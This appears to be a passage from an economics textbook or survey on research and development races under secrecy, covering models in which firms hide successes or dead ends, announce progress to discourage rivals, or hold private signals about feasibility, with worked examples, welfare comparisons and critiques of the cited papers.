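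Lippman and McCardle find that when the firms are identical, the leader never drops out, and the follower drops out only once the lead is significant. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by contrast, a tiny head start can be enough to make the follower drop out. Lippman and McCardle describe their result as lying between vigorous competition and natural monopoly. If the firms differ in efficiency or in how much they value the invention, even the leader may drop out.

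Choi models a two-stage race in which the hazard rate of the first stage is uncertain and each firm sees when the other completes it. When one firm completes the first stage, the other is discouraged by falling behind but also gets good news about the project's feasibility. Older models included only the discouragement.

Suppose a firm pays 0.4 a year to work on the first stage and would succeed at a rate of 1 a year if the stage were feasible. Completing it first would be worth 1. When the firm thinks the stage is 40 percent likely to be feasible, its expected gain is 0.4 a year, which equals its cost, so it is about to quit. Its rival then completes the stage. The firm can no longer be first, but it now knows that the stage is feasible. If drawing level is worth 0.5, its expected gain rises to 0.5 a year and it stays, whereas it would quit at once if drawing level were worth only 0.3.

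Which effect is stronger therefore depends on how doubtful the firm was and how much it could still win from second place. A rival's success most encourages a firm that was close to giving up. Choi suggests that the model may also help explain why companies sometimes shelve an innovation instead of using it.

Dosis and Muthoo give the discovery of high-temperature superconductors as an example. A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only when it is very cold. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller announced a ceramic that did so at 35 kelvin, a temperature that had seemed impossible. Their success drew more researchers into the field. Another group soon reached about 90 kelvin, and hundreds of scientists joined after a conference in New York.

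Choi assumes that a firm can't return once it has quit, but acknowledges that firms might otherwise wait for others to go first. Dosis and Muthoo let firms stop and restart whenever they like, and they add the welfare analysis. If the product's value is low, the follower gives up as soon as its rival completes the first stage, leaving the rival with a monopoly. The prospect of that monopoly keeps both firms trying for as long as the planner would want. If the value is high, the follower stays in the race, so completing the first stage brings only a lead, and both firms may give up on that stage too soon.

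Suppose each attempt at either stage costs 1 and succeeds 10 percent of the time if the project is feasible. The follower stays if the product is worth more than about 32.7. Just below that value, the firms give up on the first stage when their belief that the project is feasible falls to 44 percent, as the planner would. Just above it, they give up at 58 percent. Starting from a belief of 80 percent, a single firm would eventually succeed about 65 percent of the time, while two racing firms that give up at 58 percent would succeed about 52 percent of the time. A small fall in the product's value near the threshold can therefore increase research.

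Dosis and Muthoo attribute the early exit to free-riding, since a firm may gain from letting its rival find out whether the project works. But at the threshold, second place is worth nothing, so the entire drop comes from the lower value of being first.

The single firm does better here even though both competing firms see every success and failure. Dosis and Muthoo point out that if a product is valuable enough for the follower to stay, the leader would rather its rival did not know that it had completed the first stage.

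## Hiding a success until the rival quits

If the leader can hide its progress, the rival learns neither that it has fallen behind nor that the project is feasible, and it may give up on an invention that the leader already has. Song and Zhao model such a race using their example of a fighter jet. In their model, firms announce early successes and hide later ones, and a single firm is sometimes more likely than two to complete the project.

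### The engine and the jet

The engine stage works as before, with starting probability a, hazard rate H and a yearly research cost of c for each firm. A firm that has the engine can develop the jet, which is certainly feasible and has a known hazard rate of m. This work costs nothing because Song and Zhao treat it as part of a firm's regular business. The engine brings a reward of p₁ and the jet p₂, and P is their sum. The firms don't discount.

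A firm that develops the engine can announce it, for instance by filing a patent. If its rival has no engine yet, the firm receives all of p₁, but the rival gets the know-how, so both go on to the jet with an equal chance of winning p₂. If the rival also has the engine, the firms split p₁, as they might after a lawsuit over who owns it. A firm can also keep its engine secret and start work on the jet. Either firm may quit at any time, but it can't come back, and its rival doesn't see it leave.

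### When to announce

Suppose a firm has just developed the engine and its rival has not. If the firm announces, it can expect p₁ + p₂/2. If it says nothing and the rival gives up, it collects all of P, which is p₂/2 more. But if the rival goes on to develop the engine too, each firm can expect only P/2. If the rival already has a hidden engine, the firm can expect P/2 whatever it does, so that case doesn't affect its choice.

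The firm should therefore hide the engine if the rival's chance of catching up is less than p₂/P. In Song and Zhao's example, p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0.2, in billions of dollars, so the firm hides the engine if that chance is below one in six.

To catch up, the rival must develop the engine before it quits and before the firm finishes the jet. If the rival will quit in d years, and the engine is feasible, the chance of this is

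$$\frac{H}{H+m}\left(1-e^{-(H+m)d}\right).$$

The chance is high early in the race, when the rival still has a long time to try, and falls to zero as its quitting date approaches. A firm therefore announces an early engine and hides a late one. Let t₁ be the time when firms start to hide and t₂ the time when a firm without an engine quits. Setting the chance equal to p₂/P gives the length of the withholding period:

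$$t_2-t_1=\frac{1}{H+m}\,\ln\frac{H(p_1+p_2)}{p_1H-p_2m}.$$

With H = 1 and m = 0.5, the hiding period lasts 0.192 years, or ten weeks. Its length depends on the jet's share of the reward, but not on the cost of research or the starting belief. If the engine and the jet each brought 0.6 billion, the period would last eleven months. Song and Zhao assume that p₂m is smaller than p₁H. If it were larger, hiding would be profitable however long the rival had left.

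The same assumption rules out hiding the engine for a while and then announcing it. While a firm waits, its rival may develop the engine, at rate H, which costs the firm half of p₁. The firm may also finish the jet, at rate m, which saves it the half of p₂ that it would have lost by announcing. When p₁H exceeds p₂m, the firm loses by waiting, so it either announces at once or stays silent until the rival has quit.

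Song and Zhao prove that the game has only one equilibrium in which both firms follow the same strategy. Each firm announces a success found before t₁, hides one found between t₁ and t₂, and quits at t₂ if it has found nothing. After t₁, therefore, firms no longer receive the good news that a rival's success brings in Choi's model. Song and Zhao contrast their result with a model by Bobtcheff and colleagues, in which a solution grows more valuable as its owner develops it, and researchers hide it at first and publish it when it is mature.

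### Fear of being late, and slower loss of hope

Once firms start hiding successes, a silent rival may have failed, or it may have the engine and be working on the jet. The second possibility gives a firm without an engine less reason to continue, because success would then bring it only P/2. But it also makes the rival's silence weaker evidence that the engine is impossible, so the firm loses hope more slowly and has more reason to continue.

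In Song and Zhao's example, a is 0.8 and research costs 0.8 billion a year. When a racing firm quits, it believes there is a 27 percent chance that the engine is impossible, a 61 percent chance that it is feasible but neither firm has it, and a 12 percent chance that the rival already has it. Its expected gain from research is 0.61 × 1.2 + 0.12 × 0.6, or 0.80 a year, which just covers the cost. If successes were public, the firm would know that the rival had no engine. It would then put the chance of feasibility at 69 percent, lower than the 73 percent it believes under secrecy. But a success would be sure to bring the whole 1.2 billion, so the expected gain would be 0.83 a year. The firm would therefore continue, which means that secrecy makes it quit too soon.

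At a cost of 0.2, secrecy has the opposite effect and makes a racing firm quit slightly later. When the firm quits, it thinks there is an 82 percent chance that the engine is impossible and a 3 percent chance that the rival has it, and its expected gain again equals its cost. If successes were public, it would by then see only a 16 percent chance that the engine is possible, and its expected gain would be 0.19, so it would already have quit.

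Which effect is larger depends on whether research is profitable when the rival secretly has the engine. In that case, a year of research costs c and brings in an expected HP/2. If HP/2 is larger than c, research is profitable even when the rival is ahead, so the possibility of a hidden engine is no reason to leave. If HP/2 is smaller than c, research in that case loses money on average. This leads to Song and Zhao's main welfare result that, judged by the probability of eventual success, society should prefer one firm when c exceeds HP/2 and two firms when c is below it.

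### The derivation

Let T₁ be the time after which a single firm quits. The exit belief from the benchmark without secrecy can be rewritten as

$$(HP-c)\,e^{-HT_1}=\frac{c\,(1-a)}{a}.$$

A racing firm that has no engine at t₂ has to weigh three possibilities. Each has a probability as seen from the start, and each brings a gain or loss per year of further research:

| What is true at t₂, when this firm has no engine | Probability, seen from the start | Gain per year of research |
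|---|---|---|
| The engine is feasible and neither firm has it | $a\,e^{-2Ht_2}$ | $HP-c$ |
| The engine is feasible and the rival is hiding it | $a\,y\,e^{-H(t_1+t_2)}$ | $HP/2-c$ |
| The engine is impossible | $1-a$ | $-c$ |

In the middle row, y is the chance that a rival without an engine at t₁ develops one by t₂ but has not yet finished the jet, given that the engine is feasible. It is the integral

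$$y=\int_0^{t_2-t_1}He^{-Hs}\,e^{-m(t_2-t_1-s)}\,ds,$$

which adds up the chances of developing the engine at each moment s, times the chance that the jet then remains unfinished. The value of y is always positive.

The firm quits when the gains, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero. Dividing that equation by a and substituting the single firm's condition gives

$$(HP-c)\,e^{-HT_1}=(HP-c)\,e^{-2Ht_2}+\left(\tfrac{HP}{2}-c\right)y\,e^{-H(t_1+t_2)}.$$

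If c is larger than HP/2, the last term is negative. The first term on the right must then be larger than the left side, which requires 2t₂ to be smaller than T₁, so the two firms together do less research before quitting than the single firm would. If c is smaller than HP/2, they do more, and if c equals HP/2, they do the same amount.

The single firm quits when its belief that the engine is feasible falls to c/(HP), so if c > HP/2 it would quit while still thinking the engine more likely to be feasible than not. No firm starts unless aHP exceeds c, so this case can arise only if the starting belief is above 50 percent. If the starting belief is 50 percent or lower, either nobody starts or two firms do at least as well as one on this score.

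Song and Zhao's proof has a gap here. They make a technical assumption that in effect requires firms to enter the race and announce early successes even if the starting belief were 50 percent. No firm enters at that belief when c exceeds HP/2, so the assumption excludes the projects that favor a single firm. They need it only to prove that firms don't quit before t₂. When the cost is 0.8, a firm's expected gain stays above its cost until t₂, so the equilibrium still holds at that cost without the assumption.

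### The numbers

The next table compares one firm with two at five research costs, with the other numbers as in the example. Song and Zhao give the research times for costs of 0.2 and 0.8. The other times follow from their equations, and the percentages from the formula for eventual success probability.

| Research cost per year | Total research time, single firm | Total research time, two firms | Success probability, single firm | Success probability, two firms |
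|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.00 | 3.07 | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| 0.4 | 2.08 | 2.13 | 70.0% | 70.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 40.0% | 35.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 20.0% | 13.6% |

At a cost of 0.8, a racing firm announces an engine it develops in the first five weeks, hides one it develops in the next ten, and quits after about fifteen weeks if it still has no engine. At a cost of 0.2, it quits after about a year and a half.

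Secrecy makes the race worse by up to six percentage points when research is expensive, and better by at most half a point when research is cheap. The firms hide a success only if it comes in the last ten weeks of the race. At a research cost of 0.2 the race is long, and only about 2 percent of first successes come in those weeks. At 0.8, 59 percent do. At 0.9 the firms quit before ten weeks are up, so they hide every success.

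### Speed and the value of the jet

Two competing firms are much faster even when a single firm is more likely to succeed in the end. By the time the two firms would quit, at 0.294 years, there is a 35.5 percent chance that one of them has developed the engine. A single firm would have only about a 20 percent chance by then. It reaches 35.5 percent after seven months and exceeds it only in the last five or six weeks before it too gives up.

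For a ministry that needs the finished jet, the race stays ahead of the single firm for longer, because both firms work on the jet once an engine is announced. With a cost of 0.8, the race is more likely than the single firm to have delivered the jet at any date in roughly the first three years.

The probability of eventual success does not reflect this difference. Song and Zhao also consider a jet with a finite social value, larger than the firms' rewards. Suppose that society values the jet at $2.4 billion, twice the firms' rewards, that research costs $0.8 billion a year, and that the firms behave as before. Without discounting, total surplus is $529 million with the single firm and $459 million with the race. If society discounts at 10 percent a year, the single firm yields $358 million and the race $343 million. At 20 percent, the race yields more, $257 million against $241 million.

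Song and Zhao reverse the condition in their discussion of this variant, writing that society always prefers the single firm when HP/2 is larger than c. Their own proposition and examples imply the opposite. When c is larger than HP/2, the race stops even earlier than the single firm, which already stops too early for the planner, so the single firm is better unless society puts enough weight on speed. The abstract of their 2021 journal version supports this reading, since it recommends a single firm when research costs are high.

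When c is below HP/2, two racing firms do more research than one, and whether this raises total surplus depends on the value of the jet. At a cost of 0.2 and with no discounting, the race has the higher total surplus once the jet is worth more than about 1.35 billion dollars. At 2.4 billion, its advantage is only 3 million dollars, far less than the 21 million that the second firm's speed added in the benchmark with public successes and 10 percent interest. For cheap projects, the case for two firms therefore depends far more on speed than on the extra persistence that secrecy produces.

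Song and Zhao describe society as indifferent when c equals HP/2, but that leaves out a small waste. In the race, a firm may keep paying to develop an engine that its rival has already developed and is hiding. At a cost of 0.8, this adds about 15 million dollars to expected research spending.

### What the result depends on

The threshold is HP/2 because firms split the reward when both have the engine. If a late success paid some other amount S, the threshold would be HS. If the first firm to succeed took the whole reward even after keeping its success secret, S would be zero and secrecy would always shorten the research. Similarly, Halac and colleagues find that in winner-take-all prize contests, no disclosure policy beats immediate disclosure of every success, but an organizer who changes both how the prize is shared and the disclosure policy can sometimes do better.

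A strict rule that the first firm to file gets the patent would raise the threshold. A firm that developed the engine late could file at once and collect all of p₁, even if its rival had been hiding its own engine for weeks. It could then expect p₁ + p₂/2, or 1.1 billion in the example. Secrecy would shorten the research only if the cost were above 1.1 billion a year, and no firm starts at a cost above 0.96 billion. The single firm would probably lose its entire advantage. Whether Song and Zhao's result applies to a real project therefore depends a good deal on how courts would treat two firms with the same invention.

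A ministry could also change the rewards. If it raised their total from 1.2 to 1.6 billion, the threshold would rise to 0.8 and the single firm's advantage would disappear, because the probability of success would be 60 percent whether one firm or two did the research. If it couldn't raise the total, it could pay more for the engine and less for the jet. With 1.15 billion for the engine and 0.05 billion for the jet, a firm would have little reason to hide an engine, and the race's probability of success would rise from 35.5 to 39 percent. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, likewise find that very large rewards for winning the race discourage disclosure, as do strong rights for firms that were already using an invention in secret.

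The ministry might instead require each contractor to report a success immediately. Song and Zhao calculate that if all information became public after t₁, the firms would quit once their total research time equaled a single firm's. In the example, this would give the race a 40 percent chance of success without slowing it. But a firm with a hidden engine gains by not reporting it, so the ministry would need to be able to inspect its work. Song and Zhao recommend that the authorities consider assigning such a project privately to one firm, which needs no inspection.

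Without discounting, a jet stage that costs k a year is equivalent to a free one whose reward is smaller by k/m, the average cost of finishing the jet alone. So even if the second stage is not free, the same threshold applies with the smaller reward, as long as the jet is still worth developing.

The rule that a firm can't return after quitting matters more. Without it, a firm might stop paying for engine research, wait for its rival to announce, and then come back to compete for the jet at no cost. Both firms could try this, which might shorten the research further. Discounting would also change behavior, since a firm that hides its engine usually waits longer for its money.

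The model treats the firms as equal. In the 2021 version, Song and Zhao also study unequal firms and find that a cost advantage always brings an information advantage, while an advantage in research ability may bring an information advantage or a disadvantage. A likely reason is that a firm with lower costs can expect to outlast its rival, so it has more to gain from hiding a success. A more able firm makes discoveries faster, but its failures are stronger evidence against the project, so it may lose hope sooner.

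### Announcing a success to discourage the rival

In Song and Zhao's model, an announcement gives the rival the know-how it lacks. Firms can sometimes prove a success without sharing that know-how. A drug company can publish audited trial results without describing the drug, and Samsung showed a video of a working folding phone. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, studies announcements of this kind. Two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Both breakthroughs are known to be feasible, so neither firm ever quits, but each chooses how hard to work at every moment. Effort and its cost have the same form as in Hussain's model, and the firms discount future income.

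The race is a version of Grossman and Shapiro's. When the firms can see each other's progress, a rival's breakthrough leads a firm without one to cut its effort and a firm that already has one to raise it. The size of these effects depends on what Kocourek calls the difficulty of the research, which is the cost of effort times the interest rate, divided by the value of the patent. At a difficulty of 0.1, the formulas imply that a firm that falls behind cuts its effort from 0.35 to 0.25, while a firm whose rival catches up raises its effort from 0.47 to 0.70.

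If firms can't see each other's progress and can't prove their own, each grows more convinced over time that its rival has made a breakthrough. A firm that hasn't made one gradually reduces its effort. If it then makes one, its effort jumps and keeps rising until one of the firms wins the patent.

Kocourek then lets firms prove a breakthrough whenever they like. A firm that has seen its rival's announcement never makes one of its own, because the rival would only work harder. A firm that could announce first has to guess whether its rival is still behind and will stay behind for long. It also has to accept that its rival will know more than it does from then on. Kocourek solves this problem numerically and finds three patterns:

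- If the difficulty is below about 0.11, the rival will soon catch up, so firms never announce.
- If it is above about 0.17, a breakthrough takes a long time, so the first firm to make one announces immediately to discourage the other.
- In between, each firm would like the other to announce first. Firms announce with some probability up to a certain date and stay silent after it.

Difficulty is hard to measure directly, so Kocourek also expresses these limits as profits. Firms announce immediately if a monopolist starting the same project would expect a profit below 26 percent of the patent's value, and never announce if it would expect more than 35 percent. When research costs differ, the firm with lower costs is more willing to announce. In one example, a firm with half its rival's costs announces any breakthrough at once up to a certain date, while its rival never announces.

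Firms reveal only early successes both in Kocourek's middle range and in Song and Zhao's race, but for different reasons. In Song and Zhao's race, a firm announces an early success because its rival still has time to catch up and claim half the reward. In Kocourek's middle range, a firm does so because its rival has probably not succeeded yet and will be discouraged.

In Kocourek's race, someone always wins the patent eventually, so secrecy can affect only speed and cost. The firms do at least as well when they can choose whether to announce a success as when they must, though the differences are about half a percent of their expected profits. This is a mild argument against compulsory reporting where feasibility is certain. It leaves out the effect on buyers, and it doesn't apply directly to an engine that may not be feasible, where compulsory reporting would keep the firms from quitting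 too soon.

Kocourek acknowledges that an announcement may also show the rival that a solution exists, which is the encouraging effect in Choi's race. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, describes two recent working papers on announcements made to deter rivals. In one, Kocourek and Kováč work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing. In the other, Shao and colleagues study milestones that both prove feasibility and widen a lead, and find that firms announce them when the discouraging effect is stronger than the encouraging one. In Ding's own model, news of progress speeds up a rival that can still catch up and discourages one that faces an insurmountable lead.

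Drug trials offer some evidence. Companies register clinical trials online, so competitors can see when a drug has reached testing in patients. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, finds that firms invest less in research after a strong rival reveals such progress and more after a weak one does. This fits Ding's distinction, since a strong rival's lead is harder to close. Zhang also finds that rivals' progress discourages firms more in areas of medicine where trials usually succeed. A competitor's progress there adds little to what firms already believed about feasibility, so they learn mainly that they are behind.

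## Hiding failures and private hunches

Firms also hide their failures. Most early work on a new drug consists of testing compounds and discarding the ones that are toxic or have no effect. *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation* (Akcigit and Liu, 2011) cites industry figures showing that a typical drug search starts with 5,000 to 10,000 compounds, of which about 250 reach animal tests and about five reach trials in people. Companies record the rejected compounds in private databases, so a rival may spend months or years on one that has already been ruled out.

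### A dead end that only one firm knows about

Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, argue that firms keep dead ends secret because they benefit when competitors work in the wrong direction. Their 2013 discussion paper of the same title describes a race with two research lines. The risky line, such as a new approach to curing HIV, may lead to a valuable drug or to nothing. The safe line, such as a small improvement to an existing drug, is certain to work but worth less.

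Both firms start on the risky line, and one works faster than the other. Neither can see which line the other is on or return to a line it has left. If a firm finds the valuable drug, it patents it, so everyone learns of the success. A firm that finds a dead end tells nobody and switches to the safe line. If it told its rival, the rival would switch too, and the two would compete for the safe drug. By keeping quiet, the firm has the safe line to itself for a while.

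In the engine race, a firm never learns for certain that the engine is impossible and only grows more doubtful. Here a dead end shows up as a definite result, such as a finding that the compound is toxic, and it takes as long to find as a success would. A firm that has found nothing after a year therefore learns nothing from its own work about whether the project can succeed, and changes its opinion only because of what its rival has or hasn't patented.

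### Why a rival's silence is bad news

If the research line were good, the rival would probably have patented the drug by now. The rival may instead have found that the line is a dead end and moved on, and this becomes more likely the longer the rival is silent.

Akcigit and Liu illustrate this with a drug example in which one risky line in six is good, and a good one is worth $1.4 billion. The stronger firm gets results at a rate of 0.065 a month and the weaker firm at 0.026. The safe drug is worth $87 million, and a result on either line costs an average of $63 million in research.

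Take 6,000 such races in which the weaker firm has found nothing after 36 months. The 1,000 good lines and 5,000 dead ends then divide as follows:

| What the stronger firm has done by then | Good lines | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| Patented the valuable drug | 904 | – |
| Found the dead end and patented the safe drug | – | 3,391 |
| Found the dead end and patented nothing yet | – | 1,127 |
| Found nothing | 96 | 482 |

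A patent on the safe drug gives the dead end away, so the weaker firm gives up when it sees one. In the 1,705 races where the stronger firm has patented nothing, only 96 lines are good. The weaker firm's belief has dropped from 17 percent to under 6 percent. In general, if the starting belief is p₀ and the rival gets results at rate h, the belief after t months of silence is

$$p=\frac{p_0}{1+(1-p_0)\,h\,t}.$$

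At 36 months, a result on the risky line is worth 5.6 percent of $1.4 billion, or $79 million, plus about $8 million for the chance to win the safe drug afterwards, for a total of about $87 million. A result on the safe line is worth the same. The weaker firm therefore switches to the safe line at 36 months if it has found nothing and seen no patent. It would switch later if the valuable drug were worth more or more likely to exist, and sooner if its rival were faster or the safe drug were worth more.

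The stronger firm infers less from its rival's silence because the rival is slow. After 36 months it still puts the chance that the risky line is good at 9 percent, which makes a result on that line worth more than $130 million. From then on, the weaker firm is on the safe line whether or not it found a dead end, so the stronger firm learns nothing more from its silence. The stronger firm's belief stops falling, and it continues until it gets a result.

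A good line is therefore always exploited eventually. The probability of eventual success is one in six whether the firms race, a planner directs the research, or either firm works alone. Hiding failures in this way wastes only time and money, whereas hiding successes, as in Song and Zhao's race, can make both firms give up too soon.

Akcigit and Liu prove that this equilibrium is the only one in pure strategies (those without randomizing) when the firms and the two lines differ enough. If the firms are nearly equal, there may be other equilibria in which they coordinate on who switches.

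### What the secrecy costs

The race loses value when a firm keeps working on a line that its rival knows is a dead end, or when the weaker firm abandons a good line at 36 months. A planner avoids both losses by having the firms share every result, keeping them on the risky line until one of them gets an answer, and then moving both to the safe line.

In the drug example, the racing firms spend 14.9 years and $499 million on risky research for each valuable drug, while the planner needs 11 years and $382 million. When a firm repeats a dead end, it wastes an average of 9.6 months if it is the weaker firm and 11.4 months if it is the stronger.

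The model's 14.9 years is the combined time of both firms over an average of six risky lines, not the time a patient waits. Akcigit and Liu chose their numbers so that the race would match industry figures of 10 to 15 years and $480 million per drug, but the industry's 10 to 15 years is the time it takes to develop one drug. The 26 percent saving in time and the 23 percent saving in cost are therefore results of the model, not measurements of how much drug companies duplicate each other's work.

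Almost all of the loss comes from repeated dead ends. Akcigit and Liu warn against dismissing the loss from early switching, which they write delays the drug by almost four years. But that figure matches the gap between 14.9 and 11 years, which includes the repeated dead ends. At the model's rates, the average wait on a good line is 11.2 months in the race and 11.0 with the planner, a difference of about five days.

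If the safe drug earned exactly its research cost, a firm would lose nothing by announcing a dead end. If the drug earns one dollar more, the firm strictly prefers to stay quiet, and the total loss jumps to $19.3 million, or 12 percent of what the planner would achieve. With a more valuable safe drug, the loss is 12 to 13 percent. The jump is so large because firms in the model have no other reason to share or hide a failure. In reality, a firm might announce a failure to satisfy its investors or hide it out of embarrassment, and either motive would easily outweigh a dollar.

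Every arrangement has the same chance of success, so we need to compare a single firm with the race only on speed and value. The next table makes this comparison for the one-dollar case, using Akcigit and Liu's formulas.

| | Average wait on a good line | Expected value, after research costs |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, or one company with both laboratories | 11.0 months | $163 million |
| Two-firm race | 11.0 months | $144 million |
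| Stronger firm alone | 15.4 months | $160 million |
| Weaker firm alone | 38.5 months | $148 million |

Even the weaker firm alone does better than the race, although it takes more than three times as long. It never repeats a dead end, and the delay matters little at an interest rate of 5 percent a year.

The table counts only the firms' earnings. If patients gain far more from the drug than the company earns, the four months matter more. The race does better than the stronger firm alone once society values the drug at nearly $8 billion, more than five times what the patent is worth to its holder.

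Drug approvals per dollar of research in the United States fell by more than 90 percent between the early 1960s and the early 2000s. Akcigit and Liu's model could produce such a decline. If drugs become more valuable, the weaker firm stays on the risky line longer and repeats more dead ends. Firms also waste more if good lines become rarer. But the decline has many possible causes, and Akcigit and Liu offer this only as a preliminary explanation.

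### Paying firms to report dead ends

If firms hide dead ends to protect a small advantage, a small payment may persuade them to reveal them. In Akcigit and Liu's scheme, each firm deposits money with a mediator. The first firm to prove that the risky line is a dead end is paid from the other's deposit, and both move to the safe line.

The payment must be large enough that a firm reports a dead end immediately instead of keeping the safe line to itself for a few months. Waiting is also risky because the rival may report first, and the firm that waited then has to pay instead of being paid. Each firm must also prefer the scheme to leaving it, both before and after it finds a dead end.

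If the safe drug earns $10 million more than its research cost, the cheapest scheme pays the weaker firm $4.7 million for a dead end and the stronger firm $1.8 million. The weaker firm's payment is larger partly because it has to discourage the stronger firm from delaying. The payments are transfers between the firms, and they recover a loss of $22 million. In the one-dollar case, payments of 50 and 20 cents are enough to recover the $19.3 million.

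Akcigit and Liu don't present the scheme as practical. To set the payments, the mediator would have to know how fast each firm works and what the safe line is worth. A firm must also be able to prove a failure as convincingly as a patent applicant proves a success. This may be possible for a toxic compound, but it is much harder for something like the supersonic engine, where the firm has only lost hope and has no negative result to show.

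The firms can't easily do without the mediator. As Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, a buyer can't judge a piece of information before learning it and has no reason to pay for it afterwards. A firm that tried to sell news of a dead end directly to its rival would have this problem.

A funder can more simply make sharing a condition of its money. Under the Bermuda Principles, an international agreement of 1996, scientists working on the human genome had to put their data online, and those who refused received no grants. A ministry that pays for research could require contractors to share failed results in the same way, although it would still need to check that they complied.

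*Experimentation, Learning, and Preemption* (Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren, 2021) compares competition between researchers when they share their results and when they keep them private. It finds that sharing can lead to more research and higher welfare, but whether it does depends on the uncertainty about the project's feasibility.

### Different opinions at the start

In Akcigit and Liu's race, the firms begin with the same opinion and acquire secrets as they work. Firms may also disagree from the beginning because their scientists have done different preliminary work. Moscarini and Squintani study such a race in their 2007 draft and assume that each firm keeps its opinion secret, since good news would attract competitors. In support, they cite a 1994 survey of 1,478 American manufacturing laboratories, in which firms typically protected the profits from their inventions through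 secrecy and by being first.

The two firms have the same unknown hazard rate, which Moscarini and Squintani call the promise of the project. It can take any value above zero, so the invention is always possible but may take hopelessly long. Each firm starts with a private signal about this rate, like the result of a pilot experiment in which an earlier success suggests a more promising project. Each firm sees whether its rival is still in the race but not the rival's signal. The winner takes the whole prize, and a firm that quits can't return.

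In this model, the best estimate of the hazard rate is the number of past successes divided by the time spent on them. Suppose that the firms' shared experience amounts to one success in two years of work, and that the two pilots took X and Y years. After A years of total research time without success, someone who knew both pilots would estimate the hazard rate at

$$\frac{3}{2+X+Y+A}.$$

If the prize is worth four years of research costs, research is worthwhile as long as this estimate is at least 0.25 a year. A planner who knows both pilots therefore stops when the denominator reaches 12. With pilots of two and three years, the planner stops after five years of research in total, or two and a half by each firm.

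### The survivor's curse

Each firm in a race knows only its own pilot's result and has to guess its rival's. While the rival stays in the race, the firm can tell that the rival's pilot wasn't too discouraging. It takes this as good news and stays longer than it otherwise would.

In the example, the firm with the three-year pilot quits after 2.87 years. Just before that, the other firm knows only that its rival's pilot took less than three years, and it estimates the hazard rate at 0.27. When the rival quits, the other firm can work out that the pilot took exactly three years. Its estimate drops to 0.24, which is too low to justify the cost, so it quits too. In hindsight, it should have quit after two and a half years.

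Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder discovers that everyone else thought less of the item. They consider the survivor's curse more severe. A bidder facing an optimistic rival is likely to lose, but a firm racing against one can still win because each firm's success depends on its own luck. The rival's optimism also suggests that the firm's own chances are better than it thought.

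When the pilots differ widely, the more pessimistic firm quits too soon. Suppose the pilots took half a year and four years. The planner would again stop both firms together, after 2.75 years. In the race, the pessimistic firm quits after 2.21 years because it doesn't know how well its rival's pilot went. Its rival then learns about the four-year pilot, but the evidence is still good enough to continue, and it works alone until 3.29 years. The firms' combined research time is 5.5 years in both cases, but the last part takes longer in the race because only one laboratory is working.

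The table compares the race with a single firm under different assumptions about what that firm knows. The success probabilities account for both pilots.

| | Pilots of 2 and 3 years: total research time | Pilots of 2 and 3 years: success probability | Pilots of 0.5 and 4 years: total research time | Pilots of 0.5 and 4 years: success probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company that knows both pilots | 5.0 years | 80% | 5.5 years | 84% |
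| Two-firm race | 5.7 years | 83% | 5.5 years | 84% |
| Firm with the shorter pilot, alone | 4.0 years | 74% | 5.5 years | 84% |
| Firm with the longer pilot, alone | 3.0 years | 66% | 2.0 years | 55% |

A company that knew the results of both pilots and ran both laboratories would do exactly what the planner wants. When the pilots are similar, the race is slightly more likely to succeed than this company, but the extra research costs more than it is worth. A ministry that picks one of the two firms doesn't get the same benefit, because that firm knows only its own pilot. If the ministry picks the pessimistic firm in the second example, the probability of success falls from 84 to 55 percent.

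The race can also end before either firm does any research. In this example, a firm whose pilot took longer than 7.6 years doesn't enter. Its rival sees that it has stayed out, concludes that the pilot went very badly and quits at once, however good its own pilot was. If one firm's pilot took eight years and the other's took half a year, a planner would still do a year and a half of research, with a 33 percent chance of success. The two firms do none, because the optimistic firm can't tell whether its rival's pilot took eight years or thirty.

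### When research falls short on average

When the possible pilot results in the example are weighted by likelihood, both firms enter and stay too long in about 30 percent of cases. In about 40 percent, they enter and quit one after the other. In the remaining 30 percent, at least one firm never enters, but a planner would have wanted some research in only about 6 percent of those cases. Judged only by the probability of eventual success, the race therefore usually does as well as a company that knows both pilot results, and often better.

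Moscarini and Squintani instead judge the race by expected research spending, with later spending discounted. By this measure, two firms do too much research if they quit together, and too little if they quit one after the other, because the last part of the work then comes late. A very patient planner hardly minds the delay, so on average the race has too much research. If the planner is impatient enough and the project promising enough, the delay matters more, and on average the race has too little.

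Moscarini and Squintani conclude that secrecy slows innovation, even when the winner receives the full social value of the invention. In older patent-race models, by contrast, such firms do too much research. Moscarini and Squintani prove their result for a sufficiently high discount rate, but they don't say how high it must be or whether real planners are that impatient. Since the planner's choice is the best one by definition, a race with either too little or too much research has lower total surplus than a company with both pilots. Their result therefore gives the direction of the error but doesn't measure how much value the race loses.

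The published 2010 version leaves out this welfare analysis. In a footnote, Moscarini and Squintani refer readers to the draft and say that the survivor stays too long, which increases research, while the quitter leaves too soon, which reduces it. They neither repeat nor withdraw the claim that research can be too low on average, so the draft is the only source for it.

The 2010 version instead compares private with public signals when the firms are unequal. With public signals, the less efficient firm always quits first. With private signals, the efficient firm may quit first after a discouraging pilot. The less efficient firm then carries on, but because its costs are higher or its prize is smaller, it gives up sooner than the efficient firm would have. Total research time is therefore shorter than with public signals, so the probability of success is lower. When the firms' signals lead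 them to quit together, total research time is longer than with public signals, as it is when the firms are equal.

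## Spillovers and free-riding

Most of the races so far have been winner-take-all, so a firm gains nothing from its rival's success. In practice it often gains something. A company may be able to copy the engine without having researched it and sell its own version, taking part of the discoverer's profit. It may learn from someone else's results whether the engine is possible, without paying for the research. It may also pick up know-how, such as a better method, that speeds up its own research.

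Economists call these benefits spillovers. A firm free-rides when it does less research because it expects to benefit from another firm's. One possible remedy is a joint venture, in which competitors pay for research together and share the results. Volvo and Daimler have worked on fuel cells this way. Competition authorities in the European Union and the United States treat such ventures more leniently than most other agreements between competitors.

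### Profit that leaks to the rival

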